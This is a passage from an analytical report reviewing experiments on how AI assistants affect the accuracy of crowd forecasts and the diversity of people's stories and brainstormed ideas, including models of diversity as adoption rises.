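| Group medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group medians, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The careful assistant reduced individual error by 24 per cent and the biased one by 28 per cent. On the group measure, neither assisted group did worse than the control group over all six questions, and the group with the biased assistant did best. Schoenegger and colleagues (final version in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*, 2025) concluded that their data did not consistently support the fear that an assistant harms the wisdom of the crowd.

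On the Bitcoin question, however, many participants gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast in the group with the biased assistant was 100,000 times as high as elsewhere, and therefore much closer to the truth. When Schoenegger and colleagues queried the biased assistant directly, its forecasts were too high on all six questions, by between 13 and 471 per cent, a bias that helps when a group's own forecasts are far too low.

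Without that question, the biased assistant still reduced individual error by about 29 per cent, but it nearly doubled the error of the group medians. Fügener and colleagues described the same pattern. The careful assistant reduced both errors. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to leave the question out, so these results are exploratory, but they fit the view that the harm to a group depends on the assistant's errors and not just on people sharing it.

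The study had far less power to detect effects on groups than on individuals. Schoenegger and colleagues recruited enough participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference in individual accuracy. But six questions give only six group forecasts per condition, however many people take part. The confidence intervals for the group medians are narrow (0.51 to 0.53 for the careful assistant, for example), which suggests that they reflect uncertainty about the participants but not about the choice of questions. Removing one question reverses the ranking of the control group and the biased assistant, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen with six different questions.

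The meaning of the group measure is also unclear. Schoenegger and colleagues refer to median forecasts, but they say they took the median of "each dependent variable", which elsewhere is individual error. The error of the median forecast can differ widely from the median of individual errors. If the truth is 100 and four people answer 70, 90, 110 and 150, their median forecast is 100, which has no error, while the median of their individual errors is 20. If the study used the median of individual errors, its result describes a typical participant and not the group.

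The control group's use of an assistant is a smaller problem for measuring diversity than for measuring accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that, without a group that had no assistant, they can't rule out that language models make forecasters worse. But the control group's assistant, DaVinci-003, had instructions to give no forecasts, so it was unlikely to pull people towards a common number, and in that respect the group resembles an unaided crowd.

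The results don't include prediction diversity, and it can't be calculated from the absolute errors and medians in the table. Anyone repeating the experiment could take logarithms, as Lorenz and colleagues did, so that a few absurd entries don't dominate the squared errors. A repeat would also need many more questions and a newer model. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access in the experiment, and its training data ended seven months before the forecasts.

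### Advice that leans against people's own errors

If an assistant's errors can offset a crowd's, a developer might deliberately design an assistant to do this. *Effective but untrustworthy* (Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, 2025) tested this idea with 512 people in Japan. Participants looked at images made of dark and light tiles, which stood for a patient's cells. The patient had a disease if more than half of the image was dark, and participants judged whether it was. They judged 82 images alone, then 82 with a fictional AI's verdict beside each, then 82 alone again.

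The AI called an image positive if the dark share exceeded a threshold, which was 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60 per cent depending on the condition. Shirasuna and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate the dark share at which that person switched from "negative" to "positive". The correct switching point was 50 per cent, but most people switched a little below that, so they diagnosed the disease too often.

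| AI's threshold | People's threshold with AI | Accuracy on difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44.3% | 51.3% |
| 45% | 46.2% | 61.5% |
| 50% (unbiased) | 48.0% | 75.7% |
| 55% | 49.4% | 73.8% |
| 60% | 49.2% | 70.2% |

An AI biased moderately in the opposite direction from people reduced their bias more than an unbiased AI did. The unbiased AI still led to the highest accuracy, because a biased one gives wrong answers on some images.

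The accuracy figures somewhat favour the AIs with high thresholds because they cover only images that were 43 to 53 per cent dark, and more of that range lies below 50 than above it. Leaving out 50, an AI with a threshold of 55 is right for seven of the ten percentages in the range, and an AI with a threshold of 45 is right for six. The estimates of people's thresholds avoid this problem because they use all the images.

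Shirasuna and colleagues did not combine participants' answers, so they measured none of the theorem's three terms. Their thresholds correspond most closely to B, the shared bias in Page's formula. When an image is 49 per cent dark, people whose threshold is 48 per cent will tend to call it positive, and a vote among many of them will usually be wrong. Reducing a shared bias may therefore help a group more than it helps any one member.

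Participants disliked the advice that would have corrected them. The stronger their tendency to say "positive", the more they trusted the AIs that shared it (with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5), and the less they trusted the AIs that leaned towards "negative". If people choose assistants that seem trustworthy, they may end up with ones that repeat their mistakes. A developer who wanted to counter a bias would also have to know its direction in advance, but a general-purpose assistant answers questions on which people err in both directions.

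### How often people accept wrong advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured reliance on AI using ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, recognising deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Overall, the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

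People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When they did, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. Overall, they switched to the AI's answer in about 29 per cent of disagreements.

For yes-or-no questions, this rate corresponds to the reliance weight w. In the forecasting experiment described earlier, w was 0.41 to 0.55, but the two measures are not directly comparable.

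Accepting wrong advice 20 per cent of the time can be enough to change the result of a vote. By the same reasoning as in the earlier model of votes, people must be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time on their own for the majority of a large group to still be right when the AI is wrong. If they are right 60 per cent of the time on their own, the share of correct votes drops to 48 per cent.

The figures may not apply to chatbots. Several of the AI systems in the datasets were simple statistical models that gave a verdict or a probability, and people may respond differently to an assistant that gives arguments for its answers. In four of the datasets, some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, and Berger and colleagues found no clear sign that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

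### Judging first and combining afterwards

Berger and colleagues used the same data to test an alternative to advice called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI each judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. With two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person is consulted only when the first two votes differ.

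For each case, Berger and colleagues formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without advice, and calculated how often the procedure would have given the right answer. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

The cases of disagreement explain most of the gain.

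| | Share of all cases | Right answer after seeing advice | Right answer from the second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Out of every 100 cases, people who received advice resolved about 17.5 disagreements correctly (0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13), and the second person, who had no first answer to stick to, resolved about 21. People with advice mostly stuck to their first answer, which was a mistake more often than not because the AI was usually right when they disagreed.

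When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person was right only 47 per cent of the time, so the AI's mistakes tended to fall on cases that people also found hard. The procedure keeps people from influencing one another, but it cannot make their errors independent of the AI's, which would increase the gain. If people are right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and all errors are independent, Berger and colleagues' formula gives the procedure an accuracy of 82.6 per cent. People who instead saw the AI's advice and switched answers at the rates above would reach only about 75 per cent.

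Numerical estimates can also be collected before people see the assistant's answer, but the benefit has a different source. Mixing the assistant's answer into the unaided estimates with weight w gives exactly the same average as having each person move a share w of the way towards it. Keeping people independent lets whoever combines the answers choose w, instead of leaving it to how much people tend to rely on the assistant, but it doesn't improve the average by itself.

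The value of that choice depends on the errors. The next table uses the 100 people and the assistant from the earlier model. Without advice, the group's collective error was 9 in the first row and 187 in the other two.

| People's own errors | Assistant's errors | Everyone moves halfway | Best weight for the assistant afterwards | Collective error with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separate from theirs | 102 | 2% | 8.8 |
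| Correlation of 0.2 | Separate from theirs | 147 | 32% | 128 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | Include their shared error | 237 | 3% | 187 |

In the first and last rows, the assistant adds almost nothing to a crowd of this size, and its best weight is close to zero. In the middle row, its best weight is about a third of the total. Finding these weights requires records of how people and the assistant did on similar questions, and a group without such records could easily choose badly. But anyone could still use the unaided estimates to try another weight, or to see how much people disagreed before they heard from the assistant.

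Berger and colleagues' procedure takes more human work than giving advice, because it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. They suggest reserving the most skilled people for that role. The gain over advice was largest for the least accurate third of people, at 8 percentage points, and was 1.9 points for the most accurate third. But the procedure did worse than advice when the second person came from the least accurate third.

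Combining people's judgments with an AI's can also be worse than using the AI alone. If everyone's errors are independent and people are right with probability p, Berger and colleagues' formula implies that the procedure beats the AI only if the AI's accuracy is below

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The limit is about 84 per cent for people who are right 70 per cent of the time and about 69 per cent for people who are right 60 per cent of the time. In one of the ten datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine and were right only 51 per cent of the time, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. The procedure still did better than plain advice there, but it did worse than some forms of advice that came with explanations, and the formula gives it an accuracy far below the AI's.

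The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a similar case. The best human forecasters picked the more successful of two ventures about 60 per cent of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly 80 per cent. Adding human judgments to the model's made the result less accurate. The model's accuracy was well above 69 per cent, the limit when people are right 60 per cent of the time.

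## Experiments on brainstorming and story writing

Because stories and product ideas have no true value, researchers collect ratings of each piece and separately calculate how alike the pieces are. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that much of the disagreement about AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty, a property of a single work, with diversity, a property of a population of works.

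### Story ideas from a single source

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. Ninety-five wrote without AI, 100 could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those with access to GPT-4 requested an idea. They couldn't copy and paste the AI's text or discuss the ideas with it.

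Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales before learning which writers had used AI. The novelty score combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score reflected how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

| Compared with writers without AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
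| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Before writing, everyone took a short creativity test that asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. Writers with low scores gained the most from AI. When they had access to five AI ideas, their stories scored about 11 per cent higher on both measures, level with those of the most creative writers, who gained little.

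To measure variety, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding and scored its similarity to the average embedding of the other stories in its group, from 0 to 100. They also expressed the increases in the last row as 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of 8.10 points, the gap between the highest and lowest similarity scores among stories written without AI. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, describe these percentages as increases in the scores themselves. But a table in the same paper gives the average score without AI as 89.96, so the scores rose by only about 1.0 and 0.8 per cent.

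Comparing the increases with how much stories normally vary is a better way to judge the size of the effect than either set of percentages. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so access to one AI idea made stories more alike by about half a standard deviation, and access to five by slightly less. The percentages are poor guides because the range of 8.10 points depends on just two stories, and because any two short adventure stories will have fairly similar embeddings, so even large differences in plot may change the score by only a few points.

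The AI's ideas seem to have caused the convergence. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5 per cent more similar to an AI idea than other writers' stories, this time as a percentage of the average score. GPT-4 also received the same request whenever someone asked for an idea on a given topic, so writers working separately drew on the same narrow set of suggestions. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

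### Counting distinct ideas

Researchers can also count the distinct ideas in a group, which is more concrete than an average similarity score. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung asked people to think of gifts, design toys or find new uses for household items. Each participant submitted one idea. Raters had judged ChatGPT users' ideas more creative, by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations, as Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues report in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*.

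In one experiment, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine ChatGPT users independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. Only 6 per cent of the ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100 per cent of the ideas from people who worked alone. An idea counted as unique if its meaning did not overlap with that of any other, according to the review *AI and jobs* (2025). The review describes the toy task as an extreme case.

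The share of unique ideas also depends on the size of the group. If any two ideas have a 5 per cent chance of overlapping, about 38 per cent of the ideas in a group of 20 will be unique, but only about 5 per cent in a group of 60. Comparing this share between groups is therefore fair only if they are of similar size.

Across five experiments, Meincke and colleagues made 45 comparisons between ChatGPT users' ideas and other people's, and the ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of them. Many of the comparisons apply different measures to the same ideas, so they aren't 45 independent tests, but they show that the result doesn't depend on one way of measuring similarity. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers suspected a ceiling effect, where the task left so little room for variation that unaided answers were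 already alike. They also noted that many participants had typed similar requests into ChatGPT, so the model was only partly responsible for the similarity.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) summarises Lee and Chung's 2025 reply, which said that the original tasks concerned everyday problems and were designed to test individual creativity, so more research was needed on when AI reduces a group's diversity. This is a fair objection to applying the result directly to companies. Participants had no reason to avoid duplicating ideas they didn't know others had proposed, whereas a company can tell its staff to look for different ones. But the objection doesn't explain why ChatGPT users duplicated one another so much more than people who did the same tasks without it.

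### What the measures can miss

Embeddings might exaggerate the similarity of AI-assisted work if models write in a uniform style. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this with 200 ideas from students and 200 from GPT-4 for products under $50 that would appeal to college students. The average similarity between pairs of ideas was 0.22 for the students and between 0.41 and 0.43 for GPT-4, depending on whether the request included examples. The researchers then had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the gap remained, so most of it came from the ideas rather than the wording.

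They also reanalysed data from three other studies. The ranges in the table cover different ways of prompting the model.

| Task | Similarity of people's ideas | Similarity of AI's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Products for students | 0.22 | 0.41–0.43 |
| Problems that a circular economy could solve | 0.25 | 0.45–0.64 |
| Solutions to those problems | 0.38 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Creative problem solving | 0.11 | 0.27 |
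| Unusual uses for objects | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The AI's ideas were more alike than people's in every row, but similarity depends heavily on the task. People's solutions for a circular economy, in which businesses reuse materials, were nearly as similar as GPT-4's product ideas. A similarity of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how alike people's ideas are on the same task. Most rows compare people's ideas with ideas taken straight from a model. This shows what could happen if people copied the assistant outright, and the effect should be smaller if they add ideas of their own.

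A group with few distinct ideas can also have the same average over pairs as a group with many. Suppose ten people propose uses for an empty shop, and five propose the same café and five the same bicycle workshop. If the dissimilarity between a café and a workshop is 1, the average over all 45 pairs is about 0.56, because 25 pairs contain one of each. Ten different proposals, each 0.56 from every other, would have the same average. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore also used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the ideas. For the café and workshop proposals, eight of the nine links have length zero, so the average length is 0.11. For the ten different proposals, it is 0.56. The AI's ideas were less diverse by this measure too, and by the one that Doshi and Hauser used.

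Different methods can also give different scores for the same texts. Wan and Kalman had 32 people write stories without AI. The stories scored 90.6 when each was compared with their average embedding, but 82.7 when they were compared in pairs.

Some of the lost variety may have had little commercial value. Potential customers were more willing to buy the products GPT-4 proposed than those the students proposed, and GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less people wanted to buy it. But students produced half of the ideas that scored above the median for both novelty and appeal, and a company that looked only at GPT-4's list would miss them.

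### When AI ideas made a group more varied

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found that AI increased collective diversity. They recruited 844 volunteers, many through a newsletter for creative professionals, and collected 3,414 ideas for using a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Participants ranked a set of example ideas by creativity before submitting one of their own.

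In the control condition, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants in the same condition. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so. Each new idea became an example for the people who came next. After 20 responses, the researchers started a new chain with fresh examples, and they ran 175 chains in all. This let them observe how ideas developed as people built on one another's work.

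Ideas differed more from each other when many of the examples came from ChatGPT. The effect was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value in one condition is higher than every value in the other. With only a few AI examples, the effect was 0.11 without labels, and the researchers didn't find a significant increase with labels. Seeing AI ideas had no detectable effect on the originality of individual ideas, which was scored by a model trained on human ratings.

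Changes over the course of each chain may explain why diversity was higher. In the control condition, the distance between ideas fell by about 0.39 points per response on a 100-point scale, or about 7 points over a whole chain. When participants saw many AI ideas, the distance stayed roughly level. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this as an increase in the rate at which diversity develops, but the AI's main effect may have been to stop a decline. People who saw only one another's recent ideas gave increasingly similar responses, and suggestions from outside the chain counteracted this.

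Ashkinaze and colleagues propose that seeing AI ideas may increase diversity, while actively working with an AI reduces it. Some evidence supports the second part. Wan and Kalman describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and Chan on writing advertisements, in which similarity rose by 60 per cent when people used AI as a ghostwriter and by 32 per cent when they used it to review their own drafts. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, produced essays that were more alike and less varied in vocabulary and content.

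But the distinction doesn't explain why Doshi and Hauser found the opposite. Their writers didn't work with the AI either. They read its ideas and then wrote their own stories, yet the stories became more alike.

A better explanation is that the control groups differed. Doshi and Hauser's control group saw no one else's ideas, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' saw six ideas, all from the same chain. An AI can make the ideas of people who work alone more alike and still add variety to a group whose members are already copying one another. In the experiment on estimates by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates also became more alike when they saw other people's answers.

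Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. A direct test would require one condition in which people saw no examples and another in which they saw ideas from people outside their chain. If outside human ideas kept a group as varied as AI ideas did, the benefit would come from having a new source of ideas, not from AI in particular.

### The size of the overall effect

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which publication bias did not explain. A small effect is conventionally about 0.2 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, then with an effect of that size, a randomly chosen score from the AI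 users would be higher than one from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated the loss of diversity at 0.863 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.398 to 1.328), but it drew on only six comparisons from four studies. The newer estimate is more reliable because it includes many more studies. Still, an average of this kind can't be used to predict the effect in a particular setting, because results can differ widely, as the toy experiment and the chains of ideas show.

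The task explains some of the variation. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026), Dolan reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in very open exercises, such as listing unusual uses for a paper clip. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence of differences between those exercises, writing and visual art. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the unusual-uses task, which may also help explain why they saw no convergence.

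*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with programmers. People who used a language model wrote more similar solutions to algorithmic problems, but the study found no such effect on system design. The model also made people's code more accurate, which could itself make solutions more alike, because correct programs lack the varied mistakes of incorrect ones. However, the algorithmic solutions were more alike even when the researchers compared only correct ones.

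Researchers disagree about why some tasks produce more convergence. De Rooij and Biskjaer point to the constraints that a defined problem places on people's answers. Terwiesch and colleagues, who found the largest gaps in business ideas for a circular economy, point to the task's complexity and the vast number of possible solutions. Meincke and colleagues thought that a very constrained task might show no effect. These accounts are compatible if AI reduces variety most when a task has many good answers but models keep suggesting the same few, since answers to a task with few possible solutions vary little to begin with.

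Most of the 19 studies used text-based tools, so the result may not extend to music or to other kinds of AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that the experiments also cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, then examines how diversity changes under a wider range of conditions.

### After people stop using the assistant

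If an assistant makes people's ideas more alike only while they use it, they could recover their variety by stopping. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 university students. Zhou and colleagues appear to have published the same experiment in 2026 as *Creative Scar*. Every day for a week, the students came to a laboratory, where they listed unusual uses for an object and solved a practical problem, such as inventing new functions for a virtual-reality headset. From the second day to the sixth, 31 of them used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the other 30 worked alone. Nobody used it on the first or last day, and a follow-up survey tested the students again on day 30.

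ChatGPT users produced more novel and useful ideas while they had access to it, but by day 7 they no longer did significantly better than the others. Their answers stayed similar to one another for longer.

| Average similarity | Students without ChatGPT | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody uses ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, range | 0.30–0.48 | 0.35–0.59 |
| Day 30, nobody uses ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 |

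On day 30 the students had to think of uses for a sponge. They couldn't just repeat ChatGPT's answers about another object, but they could reuse the kinds of answer it tended to give. If they did, they had learned a common approach from ChatGPT.

The result needs replication, because it comes from a small sample and the difference on day 30 is only 0.06. Liu and colleagues report that the difference is highly significant, but each person's ideas appear in many pairs, so the number of comparisons can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The last test was also a survey instead of a laboratory session, so it is harder to rule out that some students used an assistant.

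*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports randomised experiments in which some participants received ideas or guidance from a language model, and everyone later worked without it. The researchers then simulated groups by drawing ideas at random from different participants in the same condition. From the results, they warn that people may keep producing similar ideas after they stop using a model. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect in the few studies that tested people again later, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

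### Giving people different personas

Doshi and Hauser's writers all received ideas generated from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman tested whether more varied AI ideas would keep stories from becoming alike. They had a language model write profiles of ten imaginary authors, or personas, with different cultural backgrounds, ways of thinking and literary interests. One, Carlos from the Caribbean, loved comedy and technology. GPT-4o then wrote 30 plots in the style of each persona, all about adventures on other planets.

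Two plots from the same persona had an average similarity of 87.4, and two from different personas 82.9. When Wan and Kalman ran Doshi and Hauser's original prompt 30 times with GPT-4, the plots had an average similarity of 91.0. The personas may not account for the whole difference, because Wan and Kalman used different models for the two sets. They also asked for each persona's plots as a single list, which lets a model avoid repeating itself, but generated the comparison plots one at a time.

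They then asked people to write stories under the same three conditions as Doshi and Hauser, but gave them plots drawn at random from the 300. They analysed 97 stories.

| Change in similarity compared with writers without AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser, one prompt | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Wan and Kalman, ten personas | −0.49 | −0.36 |

Neither change in the second row is statistically significant, so the stories were about as varied as those written without AI. When Wan and Kalman compared stories in pairs, stories by writers with access to one plot were significantly more varied than those written without AI, but the difference was not significant in a more cautious analysis that used one score per story. The evidence that personas preserved diversity is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increased it.

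Wan and Kalman did not include a group that received plots from a single prompt, so they used Doshi and Hauser's earlier results for comparison. Their sample was small, and they estimate that it had only a 55 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size they observed. But judging by the published standard errors, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two experiments, which is about 1.4 points for one idea and 1.1 points for up to five. The experiments also used different models and ranges of story topics, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

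Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Terwiesch and colleagues report that assigning random personas made a model's product ideas more varied. They also report that diversity came close to the human level with methods such as asking the model to reason in steps, adding random design constraints and combining ideas from different companies' models. But in the circular-economy data they reanalysed, prompts with random personas produced more similar ideas than prompts without personas in all four comparisons. In one, average similarity was 0.56 with personas and 0.47 without. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) take the more pessimistic view that language models can neither simulate nor sustain the collective creativity that comes from human diversity.

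How people choose their personas would also matter outside an experiment. Wan and Kalman assigned plots to writers at random. Carlos's plots differed clearly from those of the other personas but closely resembled one another. If people chose for themselves and most picked Carlos, the plots they used would have an average similarity of about 90, almost as high as with the original prompt.

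## Can the theorem be applied to ideas with no right answer?

The experiments on stories and product ideas don't show how the variety of ideas changes as an assistant spreads through a population. The closest attempt to measure this is a November 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*.

The study used two kinds of task, with four tasks of each kind. In one kind, people proposed a creative scientific explanation for something odd, such as stars disappearing from the sky one by one. In the other, they wrote a story of three to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Nguyen and colleagues collected about 50 texts for each task in each of 11 settings, which differed in how people and the AI divided the work.

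| Way of working | Ideas | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Person | Person | Person |
| Copying | AI | AI | AI |
| Editing the AI's draft | AI | AI | Person |
| AI revises the person's draft | Person | Person | AI |
| AI writes from the person's ideas | Person | AI | AI |
| Person writes from the AI's ideas | AI | Person | Person |

The researchers tested each of the five assisted ways of working in two versions, one with a single model (Alibaba's Qwen3) and one with a mixture of five models and many personas. For copying, they used the AI's texts unchanged, without participants.

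Collective idea diversity is the average dissimilarity score across all pairs of texts, calculated from their embeddings. The score is 0 for identical texts, about 0.63 for pairs at the median distance, and close to 1 for texts very far apart. In a follow-up study with GPT-5.4, three people sorted batches of 20 explanations into groups that expressed the same idea. They found an average of 7.5 distinct ideas in the unaided batches and 1.8 in the copied ones. Across ten batches, the number of distinct ideas correlated at 0.98 with the diversity score, so the score seems to capture differences that people notice.

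### Diversity and the adoption rate

Suppose that a fraction x of a population uses the assistant. If we pick two texts at random, both are unaided with probability (1 − x)², both are assisted with probability x², and there is one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). Let D_H be the average dissimilarity of two unaided texts, D_C that of two assisted texts, and D_HC that of one unaided and one assisted text. The diversity of the whole population is then

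D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + 2x(1 − x)D_HC + x²D_C

When few people use the assistant, an assisted text is nearly always paired with an unaided one, so D_HC matters much more than D_C. Diversity rises at first if assisted texts differ from unaided ones by more than unaided ones differ from each other. The similarity of assisted texts to one another matters only later, when more people use the assistant.

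In the GPT-5.4 follow-up, the copied texts were 0.33 times as diverse as the unaided ones. If we assume that a copied text differs from a person's text as much as two people's texts differ from each other, the formula becomes D_H − (D_H − D_C)x².

| Adoption rate | Diversity (unaided = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.33 |

A second follow-up with the same model supports the assumption, because it also gave 0.83 when half the texts were copied. On these figures, the first quarter of the population to start copying reduces diversity by 4 points and the last quarter reduces it by 29. A trial with a few users would therefore be little help in predicting what happens when nearly everyone uses the assistant.

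In the main study with a single model, diversity generally fell as adoption rose, and it fell fastest when people copied the AI's text. It fell less when people edited the AI's draft or had the AI revise their own. When people wrote from the AI's ideas, diversity at full adoption was higher than without AI for the scientific explanations and slightly lower for the stories. When the AI wrote from people's ideas, diversity was lower for both. Copying produced the largest gain in quality and saved the most effort, so the method that looks best to each user also reduced diversity the most. The quality scores are rough, though, because most texts had only one rater.

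Mixing models and personas increased diversity in most settings. The table shows how much each part of the mixture contributed at full adoption, in percentage points of unaided diversity.

| Way of working | Explanations: personas | Explanations: more models | Stories: personas | Stories: more models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | +24 | +20 | +31 | +15 |
| Editing the AI's draft | +8 | −3 | +9 | +5 |
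| AI revises the person's draft | +2 | +12 | +7 | +11 |
| AI writes from the person's ideas | +6 | +8 | +7 | +11 |
| Person writes from the AI's ideas | 0 | −2 | +1 | +7 |

The mixture helped most where people contributed least. Explanations that people wrote from the AI's ideas were already as varied as unaided ones, and the mixture made little difference to them. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the personas and how much from the models, because only about a fifth of the texts in the mixture, or roughly ten per task, came from Qwen3 with a persona. The published story figures for the third and fourth rows are also identical to three decimal places, so one set may be a mistake.

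With the mixture, several curves peaked at an intermediate adoption rate. Diversity also peaked at an intermediate rate in the earlier model of numerical estimates when the assistant's answer was far from the group's average.

### What the predictions test

In the main study, Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing unaided and assisted texts in different proportions, rather than letting people decide whether to adopt an assistant. Mixing two fixed sets of texts always produces a quadratic curve, so the shape of the curves is not an empirical finding. The empirical question is whether researchers can predict the curve for a new setting from data on other settings.

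Nguyen and colleagues tested this by leaving out one assisted setting at a time and predicting its curve from the other nine.

| Information used to predict the curve | Average error |
|---|---|
| Adoption rate and unaided diversity | 0.031 |
| Also the AI's own diversity and its difference from people | 0.022 |
| Also the AI's influence on the final text | 0.016 |

The errors are on the diversity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The best predictions required estimating the AI's influence, λ, from people who had already worked in the same way with a different AI policy, so they would not have been possible for an entirely new way of working.

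The influence λ resembles the reliance weight w, but the model treats a set of assisted texts as if a fraction λ of them came from the AI and the rest from unaided people. A population with adoption rate x is then like one in which a fraction λx copied the AI, so λ and x affect diversity only through their product. For numerical estimates, diversity depended on x and w separately, so it was higher when half the group moved halfway to the assistant's answer than when everyone moved a quarter of the way. With λ in place of w, those two populations would be equally diverse, because the model has no texts that lie between a person's idea and the AI's.

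In one of the follow-ups with GPT-5.4, participants could choose whether to accept the AI's help, and between 50 and 67 per cent did.

| Compared with unaided texts (= 1) | Diversity, free choice | Diversity, simulated | Quality, free choice | Quality, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Editing the AI's draft | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Writing from the AI's ideas | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

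Simulation predicted diversity well but overestimated quality. The people who accepted help may have differed from those who declined, or having a choice may have changed how they worked. With only 50 people in each free-choice group, small differences could also be due to chance.

### A variance without a target

Nguyen and colleagues don't mention the diversity prediction theorem, but their measure of diversity fits it exactly. The derivation here is this report's own.

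They calculated the similarity k of two texts with a function that mathematicians call a kernel. For a kernel of this kind, we can represent every text i by a vector v_i in an abstract space, called the feature space, so that the similarity of two texts equals the inner product of their vectors. Each text has a similarity of 1 with itself, so every vector has length 1. The squared distance between two texts is therefore

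|v_i − v_j|² = 1 + 1 − 2k(i, j) = 2[1 − k(i, j)]

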